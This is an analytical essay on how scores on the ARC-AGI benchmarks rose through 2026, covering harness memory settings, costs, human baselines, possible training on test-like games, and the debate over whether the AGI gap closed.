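The launch scores were barely above zero. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of about four of the 55 games and solved nothing else would score roughly 0.37%. Simple search had done better on an earlier, smaller test. A small neural network from the research group Tufa Labs won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned which actions would change the picture and tried those first.

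ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%, to see why they failed. Most often the models identified what individual actions did but did not combine these observations into an account of how the game worked. In cd82, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth action that one control rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to use the two together to copy the picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for *Breakout* and used up its moves following the wrong rules.

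A larger budget explains little of the later rise in score. GPT-5.5's run cost about $10,000 and Astra's best run on the same kind of interface cost $26,098, so the score rose almost 150-fold while the cost rose 2.6-fold. The models themselves had improved, and their developers have not said how.

Training on similar games may explain part of Opus 5's gain. It scored twenty times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but only 3.4 times as high on the Witness games. This difference strengthens the suspicion that Opus 5 had trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, although ratios between very low scores exaggerate improvement.

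### The Duke test

All these scores depend on the harness, and ARC Prize decided at launch to keep its official one minimal. Models would receive the same short prompt and no tools, because ARC Prize reasoned that a generally intelligent system should not need someone to prepare it for a new task. It based this partly on an experiment with a team at Duke University, whose work it sponsored.

The Duke researchers built their harness while they had access to three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The harness let a model search the record of its past moves by writing and running Python code. With it, a model finished all three games in about as many actions as people take. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the rest of the public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in bp35 it scored 0.0% both ways.

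ARC Prize concluded from this that harnesses built for particular games do not carry over to new ones, and that neither the way models receive the grids nor the interface was holding them back. The two examples support the first conclusion less strongly than ARC Prize suggested. The researchers had not seen tr87 either, so the harness did carry over almost perfectly to one unfamiliar game. The game it failed on is also the one people found hardest, with two finishers in 14 attempts, while half of the 12 people who tried tr87 finished it. The experiment does show that a good harness cannot make a model succeed on every game.

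Other evidence from before the launch suggested that memory mattered. Symbolica AI, a startup, built a harness in which one copy of a model directs others and receives only short written summaries from them, so its record of the game stays small. It finished the same three public games. Both teams had tried to give the model better access to what it had already learned.

### What the harness throws away

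A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send it everything it needs to know about the game so far. ARC Prize's harness, now called the Standard harness, sends the earlier grids, moves and model replies. The prompt tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can leave notes for itself in its reply.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the harness was discarding two kinds of information. Reasoning models do most of their thinking in private text before they reply, and the harness discarded that text after each action. The model could see its past moves and notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the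 history could hold at most 42 grids, while a person needs about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of vc33 alone.

OpenAI then ran the model on the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One, retained reasoning, keeps the private thinking from earlier turns. The other, compaction, summarises old history when it grows too long instead of deleting it. The figures in the debate that followed come from two different sets of games:

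| Player | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize's harness | 55 semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize's harness | 25 public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, retained reasoning and compaction | 25 public | 38.3% |
| Average human tester, OpenAI's estimate | 25 public | 48% |

The two settings almost tripled the score on the public games and cut output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI says that the model spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch, and that it followed more consistent strategies. OpenAI published scores only for the two settings together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

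OpenAI published these results on 29 July, days after Opus 5 took the record. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games. If the settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by the same factor on those games, it would have scored about 22%. This rough estimate suggests that Opus 5 was still ahead.

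Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark or built with knowledge of its format were not allowed, but general settings that any customer can use were. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had already tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's interface. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from the test setup.

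This also weakens ARC Prize's earlier conclusion from the Duke test. The tr87 result showed that the interface could deliver the grids well enough for a model to win, but the settings around the interface were holding OpenAI's model back.

### Astra's effort settings

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize also ran what it calls the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that a model's developer supplies, in this case retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the score and the total cost of a run through the 55 semi-private games at every level of reasoning effort. Dividing each total by 55 gives the cost per game:

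| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost per game | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did so, and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The 99.9% is the best of six runs, which averaged 98.3%.

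In the Standard harness, Astra scored 45 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort, and maximum effort was also the cheapest setting. On the grid puzzles, more thinking nearly always cost more. A game takes many actions, and for each one the harness sends the model the whole history again. These grids take about one token per character, so at the price TNW gives for Astra, $10 per million input tokens, a full history of 175,000 characters would cost up to $1.75 per action before any discount. A model that thinks longer and needs fewer actions can therefore cost less overall. ARC Prize does not explain the pattern, but costs in the Provider Adapter harness also fell steadily as effort rose.

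Low effort fits this explanation less well, since it cost less than medium effort and scored far worse. Astra probably got stuck on early levels more often and reached the cut-off sooner.

Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to none but only 17.5% at low effort. With 55 games, that difference is probably too large to be chance alone. It may arise because a model with no private thinking has to do any reasoning in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, Astra may have done a little private thinking, which the harness discarded. Nobody has published a test of this explanation, but it would fit what OpenAI found in July.

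Preserving memory raised Astra's score more than any effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter harness raised the score by 61.5 points, while going from none to maximum effort in the Standard harness raised it by 27.5. Among the games that Astra finished with both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. This comparison covers only games the Standard harness could handle, so the savings on harder games may differ.

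The scores with effort set to none also help separate the two memory features. If Astra really did no private thinking, it had almost no hidden reasoning to retain, so most of the 61.5 points must have come from compaction or another difference between the two harnesses.

Test-time compute still matters. The Provider Adapter run with no effort cost about $426 a game, since Astra had to read the history and write a reply at every move. Retained reasoning also comes from earlier computation, which the Standard harness made the model repeat. The Provider Adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they could hide a benefit from effort, which might show up on harder games.

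The results are evidence against compute alone as the explanation. o3 had gained its last twelve points on ARC-AGI-1 by spending far more, but here the higher score cost less.

Memory alone was not enough either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and scored 38.3% on the easier public games. The better model accounts for more than half of the 92-point rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9%, but as with Google's models on ARC-AGI-2, the exact split depends on which change comes first. Replacing the model in the Standard harness added 55 points, and preserving its memory then added 37. In the other order, using the rough estimate of 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol with preserved memory, memory added about 15 points and the new model about 77.

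Astra's advantage as a model came partly from keeping better notes. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for each game. One entry read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", an ordered plan for two coloured mechanisms, and others recorded the position of each control and the turn number. Such notes take up little of the limited history and let the model resume a plan where it left off, which the Standard harness makes difficult. The 55 points for the model therefore include some skill at managing memory.

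### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person to explore them. Instead, it says, models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

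A system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) shows the same pattern. It plays the public games through code, and in one run it finished 143 of the 183 levels and scored 59.4%. On those levels it typically used 77% as many actions as the human baseline, and it matched or beat the baseline on about two-thirds of them. In a second run, with a briefing and a map switched on, it used 68% as many actions as the baseline and scored 63.5%. It lost most of its points on levels it never finished, and relatively few to slow play on the others.

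The same paper explains how a program can need so few moves. Once the system understands a level, it writes a search routine in Python, finds a complete path to the goal and then plays it. The search may try thousands of routes, but it tries them in the system's own model of the game, where moves don't add to the action count. People can also plan ahead, but not on that scale. A low action count therefore shows that a system learned the rules from little experience, which is what ARC Prize wanted to measure, but not that it found its plan with little searching.

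ARC Prize saw Astra do something similar in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats such results separately because its human testers had no computer or even paper.

The human testers also had little reason to save moves. They received $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer actions, and a 90-minute session covered about nine games. Trying a key to see what it did was often the quickest way to learn. But the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so it describes the more capable players. On the public games, Astra was typically compared with someone who had done better than most of the people ARC Prize tested.

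People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus. Since they finished fewer than half of the public games they tried, a finished game cost around $35. Astra's 99.9% run cost about ten times as much, at $342 a game. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of solving a puzzle fell below human pay within fourteen months of o3's result, but the first system to master ARC-AGI-3 still costs far more than people do.

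### The open contest and newer models

ARC Prize also runs a 2026 Kaggle contest for agents that play the games, with the same rules on internet access and open code as the ARC-AGI-2 contest. It offered two milestone prizes before the final ranking. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs won the first, which covered the period to 30 June. Its entry, The Duck, is built around a small open model that writes and runs Python, much as Opus 4.6 did in the Duke harness. This is some evidence that the Duke approach is useful beyond the games its designers had studied, although the best entry midway through a contest may not have a high score.

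ARC Prize has scheduled the final ARC-AGI-3 results for 4 December, the same date as for ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-3 results will show how far a small open system can get on the private games, which no commercial model has been given.

Commercial developers have also made further progress since September. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology news site, includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in late November, but it measures which answers users prefer, not performance on the games. With the Provider Adapter harness, none of these models could improve on Astra by more than a tenth of a point, so only the Standard harness leaves room for larger differences between them. TNW reports that Opus 5 clears every level with a harness built by NVIDIA, after scoring 30.2% without one, but does not specify the games.

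## Did the gap close or move? The arguments at the end of 2026

By September 2026 the best scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI were 95% or higher, though Astra reached that level on ARC-AGI-3 only with its developer's memory features. Some observers concluded that adding resources gradually narrows conceptual gaps, while others credited a new idea. Still others argued that the gap had moved to tasks nobody had written yet, or that the benchmark had never measured the gap that matters.

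### Gaps yield to resources

In steps, the argument from resources runs as follows:

1. The best systems failed each version of the benchmark when it came out.
2. High scores followed after five years on ARC-AGI-1, about eleven months on ARC-AGI-2 and about five months on ARC-AGI-3.
3. What grew in the meantime was mainly the money, chips and staff that companies put into AI.
4. Therefore a claimed conceptual gap is really a shortage of resources, and the next one will close sooner.

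The scale maximalists whom Patel described in 2024 held a version of this view. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, came close to it when he wrote on X on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited Astra, trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. He also promised 400,000 more processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia sells these chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. A chip count is also poor evidence of how much compute a model took, because it leaves out how long the chips ran.

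The shrinking intervals are better evidence, but they depend on what counts as a high score. These are the months from each version's release to the first score above three different marks:

| Mark | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 9 | 5 |
| The average person's score | 61 | 11 | 5 |
| 85% | 61 | at most 16 | 5 with the Provider Adapter harness; Astra fell short with the Standard one |

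The order is the same at every threshold, so the choice of threshold did not create the trend. But the scores came from different conditions. o3-preview needed 1,024 samples per puzzle to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and the average person's score on ARC-AGI-3 is OpenAI's estimate for the easier public games. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize also revised five metrics after publishing its Astra results.

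The starting dates are a bigger problem for the claim of acceleration than the thresholds are. ARC-AGI-1 came out in November 2019, but few people worked on it for years. Mike Knoop told Patel that hardly anyone he asked had heard of it. Large prize money arrived only in June 2024, six months before o3's result. ARC-AGI-3 had a public preview of six games in July 2025, as Vahdati and colleagues note, 14 months before Astra. If ARC-AGI-1 is counted from June 2024 and ARC-AGI-3 from July 2025, the intervals for the three benchmarks are 6, 11 and 14 months, which is a slowdown.

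Those dates aren't clearly better than the release dates. The preview was small, and Chollet told Patel that the big laboratories had tried ARC before 2024 and published nothing because their results were bad. But a defensible change of starting point reverses the order of the three intervals, so they cannot support a forecast for a fourth version.

The claim about resources is also only partly true. Vahdati and colleagues asked whether the field was "closing the reasoning gap or merely masking it with scale" when the best ARC-AGI-2 scores cost $7 to $14 a puzzle. Within five months GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher at a negligible price, so high scores did not depend on heavy spending at answer time, though they may have depended on undisclosed spending on training.

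Patel made a subtler case for the same conclusion in 2024. He described a graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that plotted success on coding problems on a logarithmic scale. A small model might solve a problem once in a thousand tries, a larger one once in a hundred, and the next once in ten. On a percentage scale, that progress is almost invisible until the score rises sharply. He asked why ARC should be any different, and Chollet replied that it was an empirical question.

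The older scores fit either view, depending on how one extends them. Chollet and colleagues estimate that base language models grew 50,000-fold over the first five years of the benchmark, or 4.7 tenfold increases. If GPT-4.5's score of about 10% marks the end of that growth, each tenfold increase added about two points, and reaching 85% would take another 35 tenfold increases, which is impossible. On Patel's view, though, what matters is that GPT-4.5 doubled GPT-4o's score of 5%, and three more doublings would reach 80%. Nobody has paid to train those larger models, so the data do not rule out that training size alone would eventually have been enough. They show only that it was slow and expensive compared with the approach companies took.

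### An idea was needed, and compute made it pay

Chollet and ARC Prize instead conclude from the same record that an idea was missing, and that compute became useful once someone had supplied that idea. They argue that five years of larger language models barely raised the score, and that it jumped once models began to adapt to each puzzle at answer time. In June 2025, ARC Prize wrote that o3-preview had "marked the end of AGI scaling exclusively through pre-training", meaning the initial training on text.

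GPT-4.5 is the best evidence for the first premise. OpenAI released it after its first reasoning models, so it shows what a much larger non-reasoning model could do in the same period. The Decoder reports that Chollet used it this way, comparing its score of about 10% with people who "consistently score above 95%". That human figure is far too high for ordinary individuals, but the contrast between GPT-4.5 and reasoning models does not depend on it.

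If an idea was needed, forecasters will want to know how long it took to arrive and whether money sped it up. A rough chronology starts in January 2022, when the paper on chain-of-thought prompting showed that language models do better when they write out their steps. Knoop told Patel that he changed jobs after reading it. In June 2023, Demis Hassabis hinted that Google DeepMind, which he runs, was combining language models with the kind of search that AlphaZero uses, as ARC Prize recalled in its o3 announcement. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and announced o3 that December.

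On this count, the step from chain-of-thought prompting to a public reasoning model took 32 months. DeepSeek then published a comparable method four months after o1-preview, even though OpenAI had kept its method secret. An estimate of how quickly the next gap will close should therefore depend heavily on whether somebody already has a working idea for closing it.

Money probably helped, but its effect is hard to measure. The reasoning training itself can be cheap, as DeepSeek's was, but it seems to need an expensive language model to start from. In the ARC Prize contest, the record on the private set had risen slowly to about 33% by 2023. Ten days after the contest opened in June 2024, ARC Prize announced a record of 39%, and by 19 July a team had passed 40%. But the leading entrant, Jack Cole, had already reached about 35% before the launch with a small model that he retrained on every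 puzzle, so the prize did not produce that idea, though it may have sped up his work and drawn in others.

Chollet argued the opposite about the much larger sums going into language models. He told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because other companies copied its secrecy and because language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", so that a field with a thousand times more people than in 2015 explored fewer directions. Six months later OpenAI produced o3 from a language model, and Chollet wrote that it fixed the basic limitation he had been describing. At least for this benchmark, the work he had said was delaying progress led to the solution.

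Other approaches might have worked with similar funding. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver with no neural network. It uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide a search for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking about 30 seconds of CPU time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. The third-placed Kaggle entry of 2025 had roughly the same accuracy, but on hidden puzzles. Combined with NVARC's winning program, the solver reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, while NVARC alone had scored 24% on the private set. The two approaches evidently solve different puzzles. The result shows that a neglected method has something to add, but not that it could have replaced language models, since commercial models are still far ahead of both.

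The claim that new ideas are needed has become harder to test since 2024. In its June 2025 review, when the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 8.6%, ARC Prize wrote, "We can now very confidently say: we still need new ideas for AGI!" It inferred from the uniformly poor results that all reasoning systems shared limitations. Eight months later Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, and no company had announced a new idea that explained the rise. Either the companies had one and kept it secret, or further training with the existing method was enough.

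By October 2026, ARC Prize (2026) was describing leading systems as "neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic". That may be accurate, but it is so broad that almost any successful system could count as the new idea ARC Prize had said was needed. That claim would be convincing for a fourth version of ARC-AGI only if its supporters said beforehand which kinds of change count as new.

### The gap moved

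A third argument is that the gap moved, because people can still devise tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. When they did so in March 2025 and again in March 2026, the best models' scores fell from high to almost zero. Proponents argue that a system with general intelligence would not fail this way, so the underlying weakness persists in a different place. Chollet made this argument in the o3 announcement, before ARC-AGI-2 existed, and The Algorithmic Bridge asked in July 2026 whether ARC-AGI-4 would again reset scores to a fraction of a percent.

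The weak point is how the tasks are selected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer writes 1,000 tasks that people can do. A model always fails 50 of them and has a 90% chance of solving each of the others. On a first run, it would fail those 50 and about 95 of the others. The designer then publishes the roughly 145 failed tasks as a new benchmark.

The model scores 0% at launch because the designer discarded every task it solved, even though it can solve more than 85% of the tasks people find doable. If the same model takes the test again, it will solve about 86 of the 95 tasks it had failed by bad luck, and its score will rise to 59% with no improvement in the model. The remaining 50 tasks are a real gap, but they make up a third of the new benchmark and only 5% of the original pool.

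The 100% that ARC Prize reports for people also depends on selection, through a separate filter. Both filters contributed to the gap between people and machines advertised at launch.

ARC Prize's actual procedure was looser than the one in the example. Chollet and colleagues discarded the tasks that the 2020 entries had solved, but otherwise they targeted kinds of reasoning rather than individual failures. Models should fail consistently on tasks chosen this way, and the retests fit that expectation. The released o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort and 6.5% at high effort, without the rebound that would have followed if bad luck had lowered the launch scores. The launch scores therefore revealed a consistent weakness, but because the designers had looked for weak spots, the scores could not show how much of what people can do was affected.

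The later recovery in scores is more informative. ARC-AGI-2 scores recovered mostly because models improved, and the pattern of scores fits a solver making fewer ordinary mistakes over longer chains of steps. ARC-AGI-3 scores recovered through better models and better memory. In both cases, normal commercial development removed the weakness within about a year, as one would expect if the designers had found places where the models were unreliable rather than an ability the models lacked in principle.

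However, companies can target a benchmark once it is published, so a recovery can be narrower than it looks. On the Witness games, which companies had less reason to practise, Opus 5 and Astra scored only about 30 out of 100. The Witness games' stricter human reference probably exaggerates the shortfall, but a model that plays nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game more efficiently than the typical person who finishes it should have done better. This result is the most direct evidence that part of the gap has moved.

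Chollet answers the charge of selection by saying that it is deliberate. ARC Prize says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so each version is supposed to consist of whatever people can still do and machines can't. In ARC Prize's o3 announcement, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". He stated this test before either successor to ARC-AGI-1 came out, so nobody can fairly accuse him of inventing a new requirement each time a model passed the last one.

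Nobody can observe that such tasks are impossible to create. If designers stop finding them, there may be none, or the designers may have failed to think of them. The test also sets no time limit for the search and doesn't define regular people. People finished fewer than half of their attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so "easy" already means something weaker than it did in 2019. A machine might also outperform people at nearly everything else and still not pass the test, because it keeps failing some odd task that suits human eyes.

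A graded version would be easier to use. Before discarding any tasks, designers could report what share of those that most people solve the newest model still fails. In the invented example, that share is 5%, ignoring bad luck. The share could shrink from one version to the next even if launch scores were always zero, and the trend would show whether the gap was closing as well as moving.

There are hints that tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI are becoming harder to find. ARC Prize says it is considering how the next generation could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. Case and Danger note that ARC-AGI-4 has no official release material yet, so these plans may change. But very few regular people can improve an AI system, so a version that tested this would abandon the idea of tasks that are easy for people.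 Everyday innovation, such as improvising a tool, would fit the original idea better.

ARC Prize applies two further conditions to Astra. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Astra's action count meets the first condition's demand for efficient learning, but its score of 62.7% does not meet the second.

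Astra's cost efficiency depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prices the electricity a human brain uses at 0.067 cents per game attempted. By that measure, Astra's cheapest near-perfect runs look several hundred thousand times as expensive. But this compares the retail price of tokens, which also covers chips and profit, with the cost of energy alone. Compared with what a person is paid per finished game, the run that scored 99.9% was only about ten times as expensive.

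### The benchmark never measured the gap that matters

Some sceptics think the scores matter little, whether high or low. They argue that ARC's puzzles and games are small, tidy worlds, and that the abilities machines lack are ones people use in large, untidy worlds, so saturating the benchmark does not narrow the important gap. ARC Prize accepts much of this. It says that ARC-AGI-3 has "a tightly bounded scope and format" and deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It also repeated its statement from the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

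Determinism makes learning much easier. If pressing a key always has the same effect in the same situation, one try is enough to learn what it does there. When results vary by chance, a learner needs repeated trials and has to decide when it has seen enough. A closed-ended goal also helps, because the game moves to the next level when the player succeeds. Someone running a small business gets no such signal and has to choose goals as well as pursue them.

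The ARC-AGI-3 games leave out worlds that change by chance or while the player is thinking, and goals that are not fixed in advance. Hassabis gave another list in an April 2026 interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026): continual learning, memory across long tasks, and consistent reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 involves memory, but only within a single game. Learning one game thoroughly does not permanently improve a model for the next.

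Marcus objected mainly to Huang's inference, replying the same day that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sided with Huang, saying at Astra's launch that he personally believed AGI had arrived, though he left it to users to decide.

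Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses the sceptics of moving the goalposts. It points out that Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten criteria, several of which sound to Forrester more like superintelligence. The complaint has some force against Marcus's list as a definition of AGI, but it does not help Huang, who had given no definition, or answer the narrower point that a game benchmark leaves most real work untested.

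Anyone who cited the near-zero scores of 2020 to 2024 as proof that language models could not reason cannot simply dismiss scores above 95% as irrelevant. One consistent position is to treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Case and Danger compare the original ARC-AGI to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers use as an elementary test of machine vision. On that reading, a system that fails lacks something basic, and one that passes has met only a low standard. In 2024, however, Chollet thought a high score could mean more. When Patel asked whether a model that scored 80% within a year would put the field on track for AGI, he answered, "Quite possibly, yes", on condition that its training had not tried to anticipate the hidden puzzles.

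Which gap matters also depends on what the reader wants to know. Chollet told Patel that memorisation could automate almost any work that doesn't change, and that this would be valuable without being intelligent. Someone forecasting AI's effects on jobs may therefore care about an ability that the benchmark deliberately excluded. For that purpose, a zero in 2024 was a poor guide to how useful the models were, and a near-perfect score in 2026 is a poor guide to how many jobs they can do. Both scores matter much more to someone asking whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar task from a handful of trials.

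### How the forecasts turned out

The people who ran the benchmark made several predictions that outsiders can check.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | o3-preview scored 87.5% six months later, after training on public puzzles |
| June 2024 | Knoop expected ARC to take years to solve | A commercial model passed 85% in six months; no contest entry had done so by the end of 2025 |
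| December 2024 | Chollet thought o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute | Correct: ARC Prize estimated 15% to 20% for the preview at high compute, and the released o3 scored 6.5% or less |
| March 2025 | ARC Prize claimed that log-linear scaling was insufficient for ARC-AGI-2 | Correct for o3-preview; later models passed 90% without such budgets |
| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep dividing people from AI | Wrong: Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels |
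| July 2026 | The Algorithmic Bridge extended the trend to a saturated ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year | Correct by September with the Provider Adapter harness, but not with the Standard one |

Chollet also wrote in December 2024 that a smart person would still score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training. ARC Prize's participants averaged 60%, but it did not select them for ability, so their scores don't establish how well a smart person would do.

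The forecasts about particular systems held up well. Chollet correctly predicted that o3 would do badly on the new puzzles, and ARC Prize correctly predicted that it would still do badly with a bigger budget. Forecasts about later systems underestimated progress, with one exception. In January 2026 ARC Prize correctly judged that reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, but by then the best score was already above 50%.

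The mistake about action efficiency is the most instructive. ARC Prize now says that the lasting difference it expected still holds for brute-force methods but not for leading models. Its expectation therefore applied to a kind of system that the best models no longer resembled.

Chollet's view of how close AI is to general intelligence has changed along with these results. In June 2024 he told Patel that language models were "an off-ramp on the path to AGI", and that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but the same degree of generalisation. In December he wrote in ARC Prize's announcement that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". In September 2026, ARC Prize described Astra as a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization" in an analysis he had reviewed. He maintained throughout that no existing system was AGI.

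Hassabis has shortened his AGI forecast. He said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, in May 2026 that it might come around 2030 or sooner, and in October that it could take two to three years, according to Tom's Guide. He said that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the matter seriously, so the change may partly reflect that aim. He shortened the forecast despite his list of missing abilities, which suggests that he expects those gaps to close quickly too.

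### The four explanations against the evidence

The four explanations of a rising score that applied to o3 in 2024 can now be tested against evidence from all three versions of ARC-AGI. They overlap, and each explains a different part of that evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Where it explains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute alone | GPT-4o went from 5% to 43% with thousands of attempts; o3-preview gained 12 points from 170 times the tokens | GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%; compute per puzzle later fell while scores rose; Astra's higher ARC-AGI-3 score cost less than its lower one | o3-preview's last points on ARC-AGI-1 |
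| A new method that compute made usable | R1-Zero and o1 beat GPT-4o without outside search; test-time training more than doubled a small model's score | Companies have named no new idea behind the rise on ARC-AGI-2; the idea behind reasoning models was public by 2022 | The jump on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 |
| Training aimed at the test | Gemini 3 knew ARC's colour code; Opus 5 improved far more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness | The released o3 beat o1 without direct ARC training, by OpenAI's account; GPT-5.2 kept over four-fifths of its score with unfamiliar symbols | An unknown share of the gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
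| The gap reappears on new tasks | Scores fell to nearly zero at both later launches; the best models scored about 30 out of 100 on Witness | Designers looked for tasks that models fail; scores recovered within about a year both times; ARC-AGI-4 does not exist yet | The low scores at each launch |
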